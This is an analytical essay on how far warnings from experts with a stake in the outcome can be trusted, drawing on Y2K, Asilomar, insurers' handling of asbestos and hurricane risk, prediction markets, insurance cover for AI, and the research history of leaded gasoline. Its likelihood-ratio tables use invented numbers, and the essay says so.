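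The better evidence on Y2K comes from systems that nobody repaired. Italy, Russia and South Korea had done much less than the United States or Britain, and they didn't suffer conspicuously more. Many small businesses also did little and were fine. This suggests that some of the spending was unnecessary, particularly where a firm could have waited for a fault and fixed it cheaply. The comparison is imperfect because countries that prepared less often relied less on old computers, and they benefited from corrected software that others had paid for. The fault was certainly real. Programmers found it in testing, and a British hospital laboratory that missed it gave about 150 pregnant women wrong estimates of their risk of carrying a baby with Down's syndrome.

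The contractors' warnings about Y2K, even if right, were of little use for judging the size of the danger, because the contractors would have given them whether it was large or small. Banks and airlines that spent their own money on repairs gave better evidence, although their computer departments also benefited from the larger budgets.

### How much a warning should count

By Bayes' rule, the odds of a high risk after a warning equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. That ratio is how often this expert would warn if the risk were high, divided by how often the expert would warn if it were low. Suppose a product has a 10% chance of being seriously dangerous, which is odds of 1 to 9. The warning rates below are again invented.

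| Who speaks | Warns if risk is high | Warns if risk is low | Likelihood ratio | Chance of high risk after a warning | Chance after no warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The product's maker | 60% | 5% | 12 | 57% | 4.5% |
| A seller of remedies | 95% | 70% | 1.36 | 13% | 1.8% |

The maker's warning multiplies the odds by 12, from 1:9 to 12:9, or 57%, while the seller's warning barely changes them. Silence from the seller changes the odds more than silence from the maker, because a remedy seller who tells a customer not to bother gives up a sale.

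A second seller's warning adds even less than the first if both are responding to the same market. The rule also requires a rough estimate of how often experts warn when the risk is low. The history of famous disasters can't provide one because it leaves out warnings that no disaster followed.

### Asilomar

One such warning came from molecular biologists. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg publicly asked colleagues to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. They worried that an altered bacterium might escape and spread disease. Berg had already postponed his own plan to put DNA from a monkey virus, which could cause tumors in rodents, into a common gut bacterium. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California. They agreed that most of the work could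 resume if laboratories matched their containment to the estimated hazard, and that the riskiest experiments should wait. The US National Institutes of Health issued similar guidelines in 1976.

The warning was largely against the scientists' interest, since they were delaying their own research in a fast-moving, competitive field. But many also hoped that restraint would keep legislators from imposing stricter limits, and a reputation for responsibility is valuable. Those motives would make a warning somewhat more likely even if the risk were low.

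Their fear does seem to have been too high for the hazards they had in mind. The lack of outbreaks in the strict early years proves little, because the precautions may have prevented them, just as repairs may have prevented Y2K failures on New Year's Day. But the National Institutes of Health began relaxing the guidelines within a few years, and laboratories have since done an enormous amount of this work under much lighter containment without any known outbreak from it. Researchers also tested the danger directly by putting DNA from a mouse virus into bacteria and exposing mice to them. They found the DNA in this form far less infectious than the virus.

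It is harder to tell whether the scientists judged badly. They called the hazards potential and didn't put a probability on them, so there is no forecast to score. Pausing some experiments for less than a year could have been sensible even if the chance of harm was only 1%. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 request, later regretted it and thought the restrictions had delayed useful research for no good reason, but he could be more confident of that after the experiments had been done.

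## Insurers and bettors, who pay for their own mistakes

Unlike the scientists at Asilomar, who could call a hazard "potential" without being more specific, an insurer has to set a price and loses money if it is too low. Bettors also lose money when they misjudge the odds. Both therefore gain by being right, which is unusual among interested experts. They often judge risk better than anyone else, provided that the losses arrive while the people who made the estimate are still there to pay them.

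### How a premium ties belief to money

A life insurer might cover 10,000 people of the same age for $1,000 each. If its actuaries expect 1.0% of them to die during the year, then, ignoring expenses and interest, it charges each person $10 and collects $100,000. If 1.2% die instead, the company pays 120 claims, or $120,000, and loses $20,000 within a year.

The loss also gives the actuaries good reason to suspect their table. If the true death rate were 1.0%, they would have less than a 3% chance of seeing 120 or more deaths in a year, and a second year like it would bring that chance well below 1%. A company with only 500 policies would need 20 years to collect as much evidence as the larger company gets in one.

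Overestimating a risk also costs an insurer money. If the company charges $12 when the death rate is 1.0%, it makes an extra $20,000 until a rival offers the same policy for $11 and takes its customers. The life insurer therefore has a reason to avoid errors in both directions, while the pump engineer, who loses sales by admitting risk, has an incentive only to understate it.

Competition also has a drawback, though. When several insurers make honest but imperfect estimates, the one with the lowest estimate quotes the lowest price and gets the business. Policies therefore tend to go to whoever underestimated the risk most, which economists call the winner's curse. An insurer that underprices the risk of ordinary deaths discovers its mistake fairly soon.

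An underwriter (the person who decides which risks an insurer accepts and at what price) may never find out that he has misjudged the risk of a rare disaster. Suppose a storm that would cost his company $10 million strikes in 1 year out of 100, but he thinks it strikes in 1 year out of 200. He charges $50,000 a year when he should charge $100,000. His chance of getting through a 20-year career without the storm is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. If he does, he retires having collected $1 million and paid out nothing, and a colleague who insisted on $100,000 has probably lost her customers to him. In the other 18% of careers, his company is at least $9 million short.

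So the same company can be excellent at predicting how many policyholders will die next year and poor at judging hurricane risk, even though it pays for both kinds of error.

### What life insurers knew about asbestos

Life insurers are sometimes credited with spotting the danger of asbestos decades before regulators did. The evidence is a 1918 US Bureau of Labor Statistics report, *Mortality from Respiratory Diseases in Dusty Trades*, by Frederick Hoffman, the statistician of the Prudential insurance company. Hoffman wrote that American and Canadian life insurers generally declined asbestos workers "on account of the assumed health-injurious conditions of the industry".

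Prudential had very little evidence for this assumption. Its records for 1907 to 1914 contained 13 deaths of asbestos workers, 3 of them from tuberculosis. Three out of 13 is compatible with a true share of tuberculosis deaths anywhere from about 5% to 54%, and Hoffman called the figures insufficient for definite conclusions. He also had a British factory inspector's report of five deaths from phthisis (wasting lung disease, usually tuberculosis) in five years among fewer than 40 workers at an asbestos-weaving plant, and one case that a doctor had confirmed by post-mortem. He still thought it self-evident that the dust was harmful, and he called for a proper medical investigation.

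Later accounts overstate how much the insurers knew. *Toward an Asbestos Ban in the United States*, for example, attributes their refusals to the high costs associated with the workers' risk of disease, but Hoffman reported no such costs.

The insurers were right that asbestos work was dangerous, and they seem to have inferred this from other dusty trades. But if they had been wrong, turning asbestos workers away would have cost them only a small amount in premiums, because there were few such workers.

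Much more was known about flint workers. Hoffman reproduced figures for the men who chipped flint at Brandon in England. Phthisis had caused 21 of their 27 recorded deaths, against about 11% of deaths among all men in England and Wales. American life insurers also considered flint workers uninsurable. They therefore treated a danger they had hardly measured much like one with strong evidence behind it. An outsider who knew only that they had refused both groups couldn't have told which refusal had the strong evidence.

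Refusing people also cuts off feedback, because an insurer doesn't learn how long the applicants it rejects live. For example, Hoffman argued in *Race Traits and Tendencies of the American Negro* (1896) that Black Americans died young because of inherited racial traits, and insurers used the book to justify turning them away. W. E. B. Du Bois and other critics pointed out at the time that he had neglected the conditions in which Black Americans lived. The companies that agreed with Hoffman saw no loss from doing so and collected no records that might have shown he was wrong.

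### Metropolitan Life and the dust diseases

Prudential's chief competitor, Metropolitan Life, knew a good deal more about asbestos by the 1930s, and its conduct is harder to judge. Both companies had become authorities on public health. *The Money Value of Risk* (Wolff, 2011) describes how they paid for research and visiting nurses, partly to sell policies and partly to discourage the government from setting up social insurance. So they had a stake in what the public believed about risk, apart from their need to price it correctly. Metropolitan also ran employee health plans for asbestos manufacturers and distributors, according to Insurance Journal (2001).

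In 1929 representatives of the asbestos industry asked Metropolitan whether the dust was a hazard in their plants. Three of the insurer's staff published their findings in *Effects of the Inhalation of Asbestos Dust on the Lungs* (Lanza, McConnell and Fehnel, 1935).

Egilman, Bird and Lee (2013) make a much more serious charge in *MetLife and its corporate allies*. Drawing on depositions, trial testimony and company documents disclosed in lawsuits, they conclude that Metropolitan manipulated scientific findings and delayed knowledge of the link between asbestos and cancer. They also accuse the insurer of organizing experts to testify against sick workers and promoting a dust limit it knew didn't prevent disease.

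If they are right, the company privately judged the risk well and concealed it. An insurer needs to know the risk to set its price, but it has no need to tell anyone else, and publishing the danger would have hurt the manufacturers who were its customers.

The people making the charge have a stake of their own. David Egilman, who ran a litigation consulting firm and testified as an expert witness, repeated it with Bird and Lee in *Dust diseases and the legacy of corporate manipulation of science and law* (2014). The lawyer who writes the blog Schachtman Law replied that Egilman was the editor of the journal that published the paper and that his co-authors had been his employees. The lawyer isn't neutral either, since he calls the plaintiffs' side "the litigation industry". He left the claims about asbestos to others and attacked the claim that industry had hidden the danger of silica, the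 main ingredient of sand and flint, citing the long bibliographies in Hoffman's reports as proof that people had discussed it openly for decades. He seems to be right about silica, as Hoffman quotes a warning about stone dust from 1705.

Courts haven't decided whether Metropolitan suppressed findings about asbestos. In New York, 23 plaintiffs alleged that it had left two early studies unpublished and had removed the word "fatal" from its description of asbestosis (scarring of the lungs by asbestos) in the 1935 article. Judge McCarthy ruled for the insurer because none of them could show that they had relied on anything it wrote, and he left the question of suppression undecided (*In the Matter of the Fifth Judicial District Asbestos Litigation*, 2004). Insurance Journal reported that by 2001 Metropolitan faced about 200,000 claims of this kind and had settled about half of them, for an average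 of $2,500 each. These settlements don't show whether the claims were justified, because a company may settle small claims either way.

Honest error could explain part of the record. *An early study of pulmonary asbestosis among manufacturing workers* re-examined data from an unpublished 1932 survey and related documents, which suggest that the original investigators thought asbestosis was milder than silicosis, the equivalent disease caused by silica. Doctors who believed this might have toned down a report without thinking they were hiding anything, but that belief wouldn't excuse knowingly promoting an inadequate dust limit.

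Insurers also heard reassurances from industry. In April 1957 Kenneth Smith, the medical director of Johns-Manville, a leading asbestos manufacturer, told a meeting of the Home Office Life Underwriters Association (1957) that the work did not shorten asbestos workers' lives. His evidence included X-rays of 708 workers at an asbestos mill, of whom only 7 had definite asbestosis. But by Smith's own account, none of the seven had developed signs of it in less than 20 years of exposure. Only 29% of the workers had been there for more than ten years, so he had mostly X-rayed people in whom the disease couldn't yet have shown.

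Smith also reported that asbestosis accounted for only 6 of the 180 early retirements for disability under one company's pension plan. That count leaves out everyone who quit or died before drawing a pension. The underwriters had a strong incentive to find the true death rate, but the best data belonged to a manufacturer that wanted a low figure. The same meeting had a session on reducing or abolishing the extra premiums that insurers charged for dangerous occupations.

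### Hurricanes before and after Andrew

Florida's property insurers before 1992 were like the lucky underwriter in mid-career. No major hurricane had struck the state for 17 years, according to AIR Worldwide's *Twenty-Five Years After Hurricane Andrew, AIR Analyzes the Impact*. That record was consistent, at the 95% level, with a true rate as high as one every six years. But insurers tended to base their worst case on recent events. PropertyCasualty360's *Through His Eyes* (2012) recounts that they used Hurricane Hugo, which hit South Carolina in 1989 and cost them about $4 billion. Karen Clark, who founded the modeling firm AIR in 1987, later told Business Insurance that people had put the worst case at about $7 billion.

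Clark's firm replaced the short historical record with a long simulated one. A catastrophe model simulates thousands of possible years, with storms whose landfall, strength and path follow the patterns in weather records. For each storm, it calculates the wind at every insured building, estimates the damage based on the building's construction, and adds up the claims. If losses exceed $15 billion in 100 of 10,000 simulated years, the estimated annual chance of such a loss is 1%. These calculations require the buildings' locations, but before Andrew, reinsurers (companies that insure insurers) had asked their clients only for premium totals by state and type of policy.

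At the start of the 1992 season, AIR's model showed that a major hurricane striking Miami could cost insurers more than $30 billion. Few people believed it, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Are Insurers Prepared for Hurricane Andrew II* (2016). Reinsurers trusted the traditional formulas that had made them money for decades.

Andrew came ashore south of Miami on August 24. Within hours AIR estimated the insured loss at about $13 billion, while the rest of the industry was projecting around $5 billion, according to Insurance Journal's *Viewpoint* (2026). Churney and Ma (2012), who worked for AIR, recall that insurers were skeptical of the higher figure. The final loss was about $15.5 billion, and 11 insurance companies failed. Their owners lost their capital, but policyholders and the funds that back failed insurers had to bear the remaining losses, so even here the people who made the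 mistake didn't pay for all of it.

Clark (1992) wrote in *Hurricane Andrew's Message to Insurers* that the damage "should have come as no surprise". She was selling an alternative to the industry's methods, and much of the published history comes from her firm or the insurance trade press. Her estimate still deserves more weight than a warning from someone selling the remedy normally would, because she gave a number before the losses were known. It was about 16% too low, while the industry's was too low by roughly two-thirds.

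One good estimate doesn't show that a model is calibrated. AIR made this one after the storm had landed, so it is little evidence of how well the model predicted the frequency of such storms. Models have also missed whole causes of damage. Early estimates of insured losses from Hurricane Katrina in 2005 were mostly far below the eventual total of about $41 billion, partly because the models dealt poorly with flooding after levees broke.

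Insurers did learn from Hurricane Andrew, but it took the largest insured loss in history up to then to change their minds. They had estimated the risk of natural disasters mostly by rules of thumb, and had ignored catastrophe models while those rules were still making money. By the time Fortune published *A New Way to Bet on Disasters* (1997), they were widely using the models.

### Asbestos at Lloyd's of London

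Few experts have risked more of their own money than the investors at Lloyd's, the London insurance market. These private individuals, known as Names, pledged their entire personal wealth to back the policies that professional underwriters wrote for them, with no limit on what they could owe if claims exceeded premiums.

In the mid-20th century, Lloyd's underwriters sold liability insurance to many American companies that made or used asbestos. The policies typically covered injuries that occurred while the policy was in force, no matter when the victim sued. A worker who breathed asbestos dust in 1955 might fall ill in 1980 and claim on the 1955 policy. American courts made this worse for insurers by ruling, in some important cases, that they could be liable under every policy in force from first exposure to diagnosis.

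Lloyd's accounting moved these losses to other people. Names joined syndicates for one year at a time. After about three years, a syndicate closed that year's books by paying its successor to take over any remaining claims. If the underwriter estimated those claims too low, the departing Names kept profits they hadn't earned, and the shortfall passed to the next group and then to the one after it.

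Someone who joined in 1982 could therefore owe money on a policy that an underwriter had priced before she was born. Lloyd's lost about £8 billion on the years 1988 to 1992, from asbestos, pollution and a series of natural and industrial disasters, and many Names were ruined. Unlimited liability gave them a very strong reason to want accurate estimates, but it did nothing to improve the estimates other people had made 30 years earlier.

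Some Names accused Lloyd's of knowing about the asbestos losses and recruiting new investors to share them. English courts rejected the fraud claim in 2000 and again on appeal in 2002, although the Court of Appeal found that Lloyd's had described its auditing of future claims as more rigorous than it was. If the courts were right, the losses came more from error and poor checking than from concealment, and people who risked everything they owned failed to insist on better checking.

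### Reading a probability from a price

Bettors usually get feedback much faster. On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A trader who thinks the chance is 40% will pay 30 cents, because she expects to get back 40 cents on average. Her buying pushes the price up, and people who think the chance is lower sell to her. Observers read the price as a rough probability, so 35 cents means about 35%.

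Bookmakers' odds of 4 to 1 imply a 20% chance of winning, because a bettor who gains $4 on each winning $1 bet breaks even by winning one time in five. The implied probabilities of all the horses in a race add up to more than 100% because the bookmaker builds in a margin. If they add up to 120%, dividing each by 1.2 roughly corrects for the margin.

Even that correction leaves a well-known error, which economists call the favorite-longshot bias. The economists Erik Snowberg and Justin Wolfers (2010) examined more than six million starts in American horse races. Always betting on the favorite would have lost about 5.5% of the money staked, betting at random about 23%, and betting on horses at 100 to 1 or longer about 61%. A 61% loss at exactly 100 to 1 would mean that the horse wins about once in 260 races, although the odds imply once in 101.

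Racing bettors stake their own money and learn the result within minutes, yet the odds on longshots are still inaccurate. Snowberg and Wolfers concluded that misperception of small probabilities explains this pattern better than a taste for risk does. The track's cut helps the error persist. A bettor who knows that favorites are underpriced will still lose about 5.5% by backing them all, so he can't profit by correcting the odds.

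Modern exchanges have the same problem. Constantin Bürgi, Wanying Deng and Karl Whelan (2025) analyzed more than 300,000 contracts on Kalshi, a US prediction market. Prices were informative and became more accurate as the deadline approached. But people who bought contracts for less than 10 cents lost more than 60% of their money on average. A 5-cent contract with that return pays off about 2% of the time. This makes market prices a less reliable guide to the risk of disasters, most of which are unlikely enough to belong in this price range.

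### When insiders bet

Prediction markets have also given interested experts a reason to reveal what they think. Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz studied internal markets at Google, Ford and a third company, where employees bet on outcomes such as product launches and weekly car sales. The market prices were more accurate than the companies' own expert forecasts, with an average squared error up to 25% lower. The prizes were small, so the employees' stake in the company's success and in their own projects could easily have outweighed them.

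Google's employees were still too optimistic about Google, but the bias shrank over time, and the more experienced and successful traders tended to bet against it. The employees did better than the stock analysts, whose labor market rewarded optimism. This suggests that even a modest game can reduce insiders' bias if the questions resolve every few weeks and the same people keep playing.

Psychologists were also too hopeful about their own field, though they could tell stronger studies from weaker ones. Anna Dreber and colleagues (2015) gave psychologists money to bet on whether the results of published studies would hold up when other researchers repeated them. For 41 studies, the average final price implied a 55% chance of success, but only 16 (39%) succeeded. Still, the market price was on the right side of 50% for 71% of the studies, compared with 58% for a survey of the participants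 before trading began.

### Bets that nobody can collect

Betting markets work much less well for distant events, because bettors have to tie up their money. At 4% interest, $1 in ten years is worth 68 cents today. Suppose everyone agrees that an event has a 5% chance of happening by then. A "yes" contract, which pays $1 if the event happens, is worth only 3.4 cents now, and a "no" contract, which pays $1 if it doesn't, is worth 64 cents. Because the two contracts together cost $1, nobody would buy "no" unless "yes" cost at least 36 cents. The price of "yes" could therefore stay almost anywhere between about 3 and 36 cents without giving people who believe 5% a reason to trade. An exchange can reduce the problem by paying interest on stakes, but few people will research a question thoroughly for a profit ten years away.

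Extinction is a worse subject for bets because nobody would be left to collect. A contract that pays out after humanity ends is worthless even to someone certain that it will end, so its price should be close to zero whatever people believe.

One way around this is to pay the pessimist first. In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that AI is likely to kill everyone, took $100 from the economist Bryan Caplan, who is skeptical. Yudkowsky agreed to return $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hadn't ended the world by January 1, 2030. Ignoring interest, he would expect to profit only if he put the chance of that above 50%. But the bet is effectively a loan, so its terms also depend on how much the borrower wants cash now and whether the lender trusts him to repay it. And if Yudkowsky is right, winning won't give him any influence over later estimates.

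### Insurers and AI

Many insurers would prefer not to cover AI risks unintentionally. Ordinary business liability policies often don't mention AI, so a company whose chatbot defames someone may already be covered for a risk its insurer never priced. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions at that point. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, began offering optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

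Other firms have begun selling AI cover, with narrow terms. A policy that the startup Armilla launched through Lloyd's in 2025 covers claims over a faulty AI tool only if the tool performed worse than the insurer expected after assessing it, for instance by falling from 95% correct answers to 85%. An insurer can price that risk much as it prices the risk of death, because chatbots answer a great many questions and someone can count the errors. It is much less clear how anyone would price the risk of an AI system launching a cyberattack on a power grid.

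Frontier AI developers appear to have limited insurance. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, although one of the newspaper's sources said the true figure was much lower. The month before, Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a single copyright case.

An insurer may exclude AI risks because it expects large losses, because it doesn't know what to expect, or because the losses would all come at once. So although insurers back their opinions with money, an exclusion doesn't necessarily mean that the insurer thinks AI is dangerous. A hypothetical example shows how much the last reason matters. An insurer covers 10,000 businesses that use AI, and each has a 1% chance per year of a $100,000 loss.

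| | Each business's system fails independently | All use one model, which fails everywhere or nowhere |
|---|---|---|
| Average claims per year | $10 million | $10 million |
| Claims in most years | $7 million to $13 million | Nothing |
| Claims in the worst year out of 100 | About $12 million | $1 billion |

Each business faces the same risk in both cases. The insurer could cover the independent failures with modest reserves, but it would need about $1 billion to survive the shared one. It might sensibly refuse to insure the second group even if it knew every probability exactly.

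Earlier refusals don't help much in choosing among these explanations. Life insurers turned away asbestos workers on very little data, and the danger was real. Insurers also excluded the year 2000 problem, which caused few losses, though that may be because the software was repaired in time. After the September 11 attacks, many insurers excluded terrorism until Congress agreed to share the cost, and the United States hasn't had a comparable loss since. Since insurers have withdrawn both from risks that turned out badly and from risks that didn't, a withdrawal from AI is better evidence that they can't price the risk than that they judge it to be high.

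A quoted price would be more informative. If insurers charged one frontier developer twice as much as another for the same cover, or offered a discount for a particular safeguard, outsiders would learn something about what people with money at stake believed. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that governments quickly approve or reject the requests for exclusions, and that they require explicit insurance when they buy from frontier developers. These steps could lead insurers to quote such prices. Two of the paper's authors work for the AI Underwriting Company, a startup that insures AI systems and would presumably benefit from the insurance requirement.

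Even a competitive price would not reflect the full damage from the largest disasters, because an insurer never pays more than the policy's limit. With a limit of $50 million, a 1-in-1,000 chance of an accident adds $50,000 to the annual premium, whether the accident would cause $50 million or $100 billion in damage.

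## Leaded gasoline and the control of exposure data

An insurer that underestimates a risk eventually has to pay the claims. The makers of leaded gasoline could sell it for decades without paying for the harm it did to the public, and they funded most of the research that might have revealed that harm.

Lead in gasoline stops engines from knocking, which happens when fuel in a high-compression engine burns too suddenly. In December 1921, a General Motors laboratory found that a few grams of tetraethyl lead per gallon prevented knocking. Kovarik (2005), in *ETHYL*, reports that a penny's worth would treat a gallon, and that Thomas Midgley, who ran the laboratory, thought the product could earn about $36 million a year. Leaded gasoline went on sale in February 1923, and the following year General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey set up the Ethyl company to market the additive.

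### Selling first and studying later

Physicians already knew that lead was a slow poison that builds up in the body. In October 1922 the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust from leaded gasoline would probably hang over busy streets. *A 'Gift of God'?* (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985) recounts that a division director at the service opposed a study because it might take a year and ordinary use would show whether the fuel was dangerous. Ordinary use can reveal a poison that acts within days, but it is a poor test for small doses of lead, whose effects take a long time to appear and have no distinctive early symptoms.

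When the Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, asked about the danger, Midgley replied that nobody had collected experimental data. General Motors then paid the US Bureau of Mines to study animals exposed to exhaust. The first contract, in September 1923, left the bureau fairly free to report its conclusions. By June 1924 General Motors had the right to comment on manuscripts before publication, and two months later Ethyl gained the right to approve them.

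In October 1924, 5 of the 49 workers in Standard Oil's tetraethyl lead plant at Bayway, New Jersey, died, and 35 others suffered tremors, hallucinations and other severe symptoms. The day after the fifth death, the U.S. Bureau of Mines, which had tested exhaust from leaded gasoline on animals, announced that a dangerous accumulation of lead in the streets seemed unlikely. Alice Hamilton, a Harvard physician and leading authority on industrial poisons, pointed out that the bureau had kept the animals' cages well ventilated and hadn't let lead dust build up, so the experiment had largely left out the exposure that worried the critics.

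### The 1925 conference and the committee's study

Cumming called a conference in Washington on May 20, 1925. He told the participants that even if they found tetraethyl lead harmful, no federal law gave his service jurisdiction over shipments of it, according to the US Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference to Determine Whether or Not There Is a Public Health Question* (1925).

Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist who studied exhaust gases, estimated that a person would inhale about half a milligram of lead in ten hours of heavy traffic. He based this on the carbon monoxide in busy streets and the ratio of lead to carbon monoxide in exhaust. He thought a milligram a day would almost certainly cause lead poisoning. Joseph Aub of Harvard calculated that adding lead to all American gasoline would scatter 50,000 tons of lead a year, and he wanted proof beforehand that this wouldn't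 poison people.

Robert Kehoe, a young physician at the University of Cincinnati, replied on the industry's behalf. General Motors had hired him the year before to investigate the poisoning of its workers. He promised that if the discussion showed "an actual hazard", the company would immediately stop selling leaded gasoline. But he said it couldn't give up such a useful material because of opinions.

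Ethyl suspended sales, and the conference asked for a committee of seven experts, paid entirely from public funds, to report by January. The committee examined 252 men in Dayton and Cincinnati, including 134 who drove or serviced cars that used leaded gasoline. It found some damage to red blood cells but no obvious cases of clinical lead poisoning. In January 1926 it concluded that there were "no good grounds" for prohibiting leaded gasoline, provided that proper regulations controlled its distribution and use.

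The committee examined no children and found no cases of poisoning among 134 men. By the rule of three, finding no cases in a group that size puts an upper bound of about 2.2% on the rate of poisoning. If two years of exposure had poisoned 1 man in 100, the committee would still have had about a one-in-four chance of seeing no cases.

The committee depended on Ethyl for data on street exposure. The company's laboratory calculated that 70% of the lead stayed in the engine and that half of the rest went into the crankcase oil, so only 15% would reach the air. Using these figures, committee member Reid Hunt tentatively estimated that traffic would add 0.02 micrograms of lead per cubic meter of air. City air in the 1960s contained more than 1 microgram per cubic meter.

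Kovarik objects that the laboratory ran its engine for only 1,000 hours, and that lead would have built up inside it only at first. He is probably right, but this can't explain the whole discrepancy. If all the lead eventually escaped, Hunt's estimate would rise about sevenfold, to 0.13 micrograms per cubic meter. Growth in traffic or some other error must explain the rest. Henderson's estimate was more than 100 micrograms, far too high for ordinary city air, though he was describing the worst streets. Without independent measurements of street air, experts on the two sides differed by a factor of about 5,000.

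The committee knew its study was too short and warned that longer use might cause chronic disease. It urged Congress to pay for further research under the Surgeon General. Nriagu (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*, reports that the Public Health Service instead took Kehoe's advice to let "the industry most concerned" pay.

### The Kehoe paradigm

The industry built Kehoe a laboratory at the University of Cincinnati, the Kettering Laboratory, and paid his salary apart from $1 a year from the university. He was also Ethyl's medical director. Nriagu calls the position he had taken at the conference the Kehoe paradigm. It has four premises:

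1. Leaded gasoline has large and immediate benefits.
2. The danger to the public is so far a matter of opinion.
3. Only facts should count against a product this useful, so sales should continue until someone demonstrates an actual hazard.
4. If someone does, the company will stop selling it.

Premise 2 was partly true in 1925, but mainly because nobody had done an adequate study. Premise 4 was a promise no one could enforce, and the company would have a large say in whether a demonstration was good enough. The argument depends most on premise 3, which is reasonable only if somebody is looking for the hazard and would report it.

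Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 30% chance that a product is harming the public. If it is, an independent laboratory has an 80% chance of finding and publishing the harm within ten years, while the manufacturer's laboratory has a 10% chance. Neither ever reports harm that isn't there. Ten years pass without a finding.

| Who did the research | Chance of harm before | Chance of harm after ten years without a finding |
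|---|---|---|
| Independent laboratory | 30% | 0.06 / 0.76, or about 8% |
| Manufacturer's laboratory | 30% | 0.27 / 0.97, or about 28% |

If the independent laboratory reports no harm, that is evidence that the product is safe, but the same report from the manufacturer is almost no evidence. Under Kehoe's rule, the product stays on sale in both cases.

The manufacturer also influences how long it takes to demonstrate a harm. If each year of research has a 10% chance of demonstrating a real harm, the demonstration will take ten years on average. At 2%, it will take fifty. A company can lower the chance without falsifying anything, by funding studies of healthy adult workers instead of children, or by looking for paralysis instead of lower test scores.

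In 1966 Kehoe told a Senate committee that his laboratory had done most of the research on lead in the general population, with money from the makers of lead additives. The effects outlasted his influence. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead from Gasoline* reports that when the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) first proposed limits on health grounds, in 1972, the official in charge had difficulty finding scientists who would support them publicly. Few published studies backed the scientists who did.

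### The case for waiting

A serious argument supported Kehoe's demand for facts. Nriagu quotes J. F. Cole, who defended leaded gasoline in 1975 by pointing out that people who wanted proof of safety never defined "proof". No study can rule out every effect of a substance, including effects nobody has thought to measure, so a society that banned every product it couldn't prove absolutely safe would have very few left.

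Acting on suspicion also has drawbacks. Lead let manufacturers build engines that got more work out of each gallon, at a time when many experts expected oil to run short. One alternative for preventing knocking was benzene, which causes leukemia. Some early warnings were also exaggerated. Henderson told newspapers that a faulty car could cause "gas poisoning and mania" along Fifth Avenue, although the fuel on sale contained only about one part of lead in 1,300.

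These points justify rejecting a demand for absolute proof, but not allowing unlimited sales while the manufacturer runs the research. The committee had already suggested continuing sales under regulation while the government kept studying the effects. One member, C.-E. A. Winslow, also wanted an intensive search for less poisonous additives.

How much would be lost by giving up tetraethyl lead depended on the alternatives, and the companies knew more about those than anyone else. Midgley had written in 1922 that alcohol and benzene reduced knocking, but in April 1925 he told a meeting of chemists that, so far as science knew, tetraethyl lead was the only material available. Kovarik says that Midgley's superior, Charles Kettering, also denied at the conference that alternatives existed. The transcript is less clear, because Kettering said that alcohols and some other fuels prevented knocking,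 but that this couldn't be done for the great bulk of gasoline. He may have meant that there wasn't enough of them, or that they cost too much.

Reversing the burden of proof wouldn't have been enough either. If Ethyl had needed to prove safety but still controlled the research, it could have offered Kehoe's studies as proof. If committed opponents of lead had controlled the research, they could have withheld approval forever.

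### Typical lead and natural lead

At the 1925 conference, Kehoe reported that people with no known exposure excreted as much lead as the tetraethyl lead workers he had examined. Aub replied that normal people had no lead in their urine or stools. On this point Kehoe was closer to the truth, since most Americans did have lead in their bodies. But he wrongly concluded that this lead was natural and therefore harmless.

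Robert Kehoe's comparison groups had also been exposed to lead. Needleman (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, describes how the first group worked in the same Dayton plant as the men who handled tetraethyl lead. When critics objected, Kehoe went to a village outside Mexico City and found lead in the residents too. He also found it in the dishes they ate from, but dismissed this as unimportant.

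Kehoe then ran balance studies, in which volunteers ate or breathed measured amounts of lead for months or years. He found that they usually reached an equilibrium and excreted as much as they took in, which he considered evidence that the body could cope with lead. A simple model shows why this doesn't follow. Suppose someone takes in an amount I each day and excretes a fraction k of all the lead in the body, B. The burden rises until excretion matches intake:

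kB = I, so B = I/k

If k is 1%, a person who takes in 1 unit a day ends up carrying 100 units, and a person who takes in 100 units a day ends up carrying 10,000. Both are in perfect balance. Equilibrium shows that the burden has stopped rising, but it doesn't show that the burden is safe. (Real bodies are more complicated, because bones store lead for years.)

His threshold for harm had a similar weakness. He held that lead poisoning didn't occur in young children whose blood contained less than about 80 micrograms per 100 grams. But he counted only illness that a physician could recognize, so his definition of harm excluded any damage too subtle to notice in an examination.

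The challenge came from Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) who had calculated the age of the Earth from the lead in a meteorite. This required measuring tiny amounts of different lead isotopes (lead atoms with different masses). He kept finding far more lead than he expected because his reagents, the air and even his own hair contained it. He filtered the air and purified the water and chemicals in his laboratory until he could measure a sample without adding lead to it.

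Contamination in other laboratories had hidden how unusual modern lead levels were. Suppose dust adds 20 units of lead to every sample. A prehistoric bone containing 1 unit would measure 21, and a modern bone containing 100 would measure 120, so a hundredfold difference would look less than sixfold.

According to Caltech's account, Patterson and his colleagues found much more lead at the surface of the ocean than deeper down. They also collected snow high on Mount Lassen in northern California. The lead isotopes in the snow matched those in Los Angeles air and gasoline samples but differed from those in prehistoric seabed sediments, so natural sources couldn't easily explain the lead.

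In 1965 Patterson estimated that preindustrial air had contained about 0.0005 micrograms of lead per cubic meter and that Americans carried about 100 times the natural amount of lead in their bodies. Kehoe had concluded from his chamber experiments that air was safe up to about 100 micrograms per cubic meter. City air contained a little over 1 microgram, which was about 1% of Kehoe's limit and 2,000 times Patterson's natural level. Patterson and Kehoe could therefore agree on the measurement and still disagree completely about whether it was alarming.

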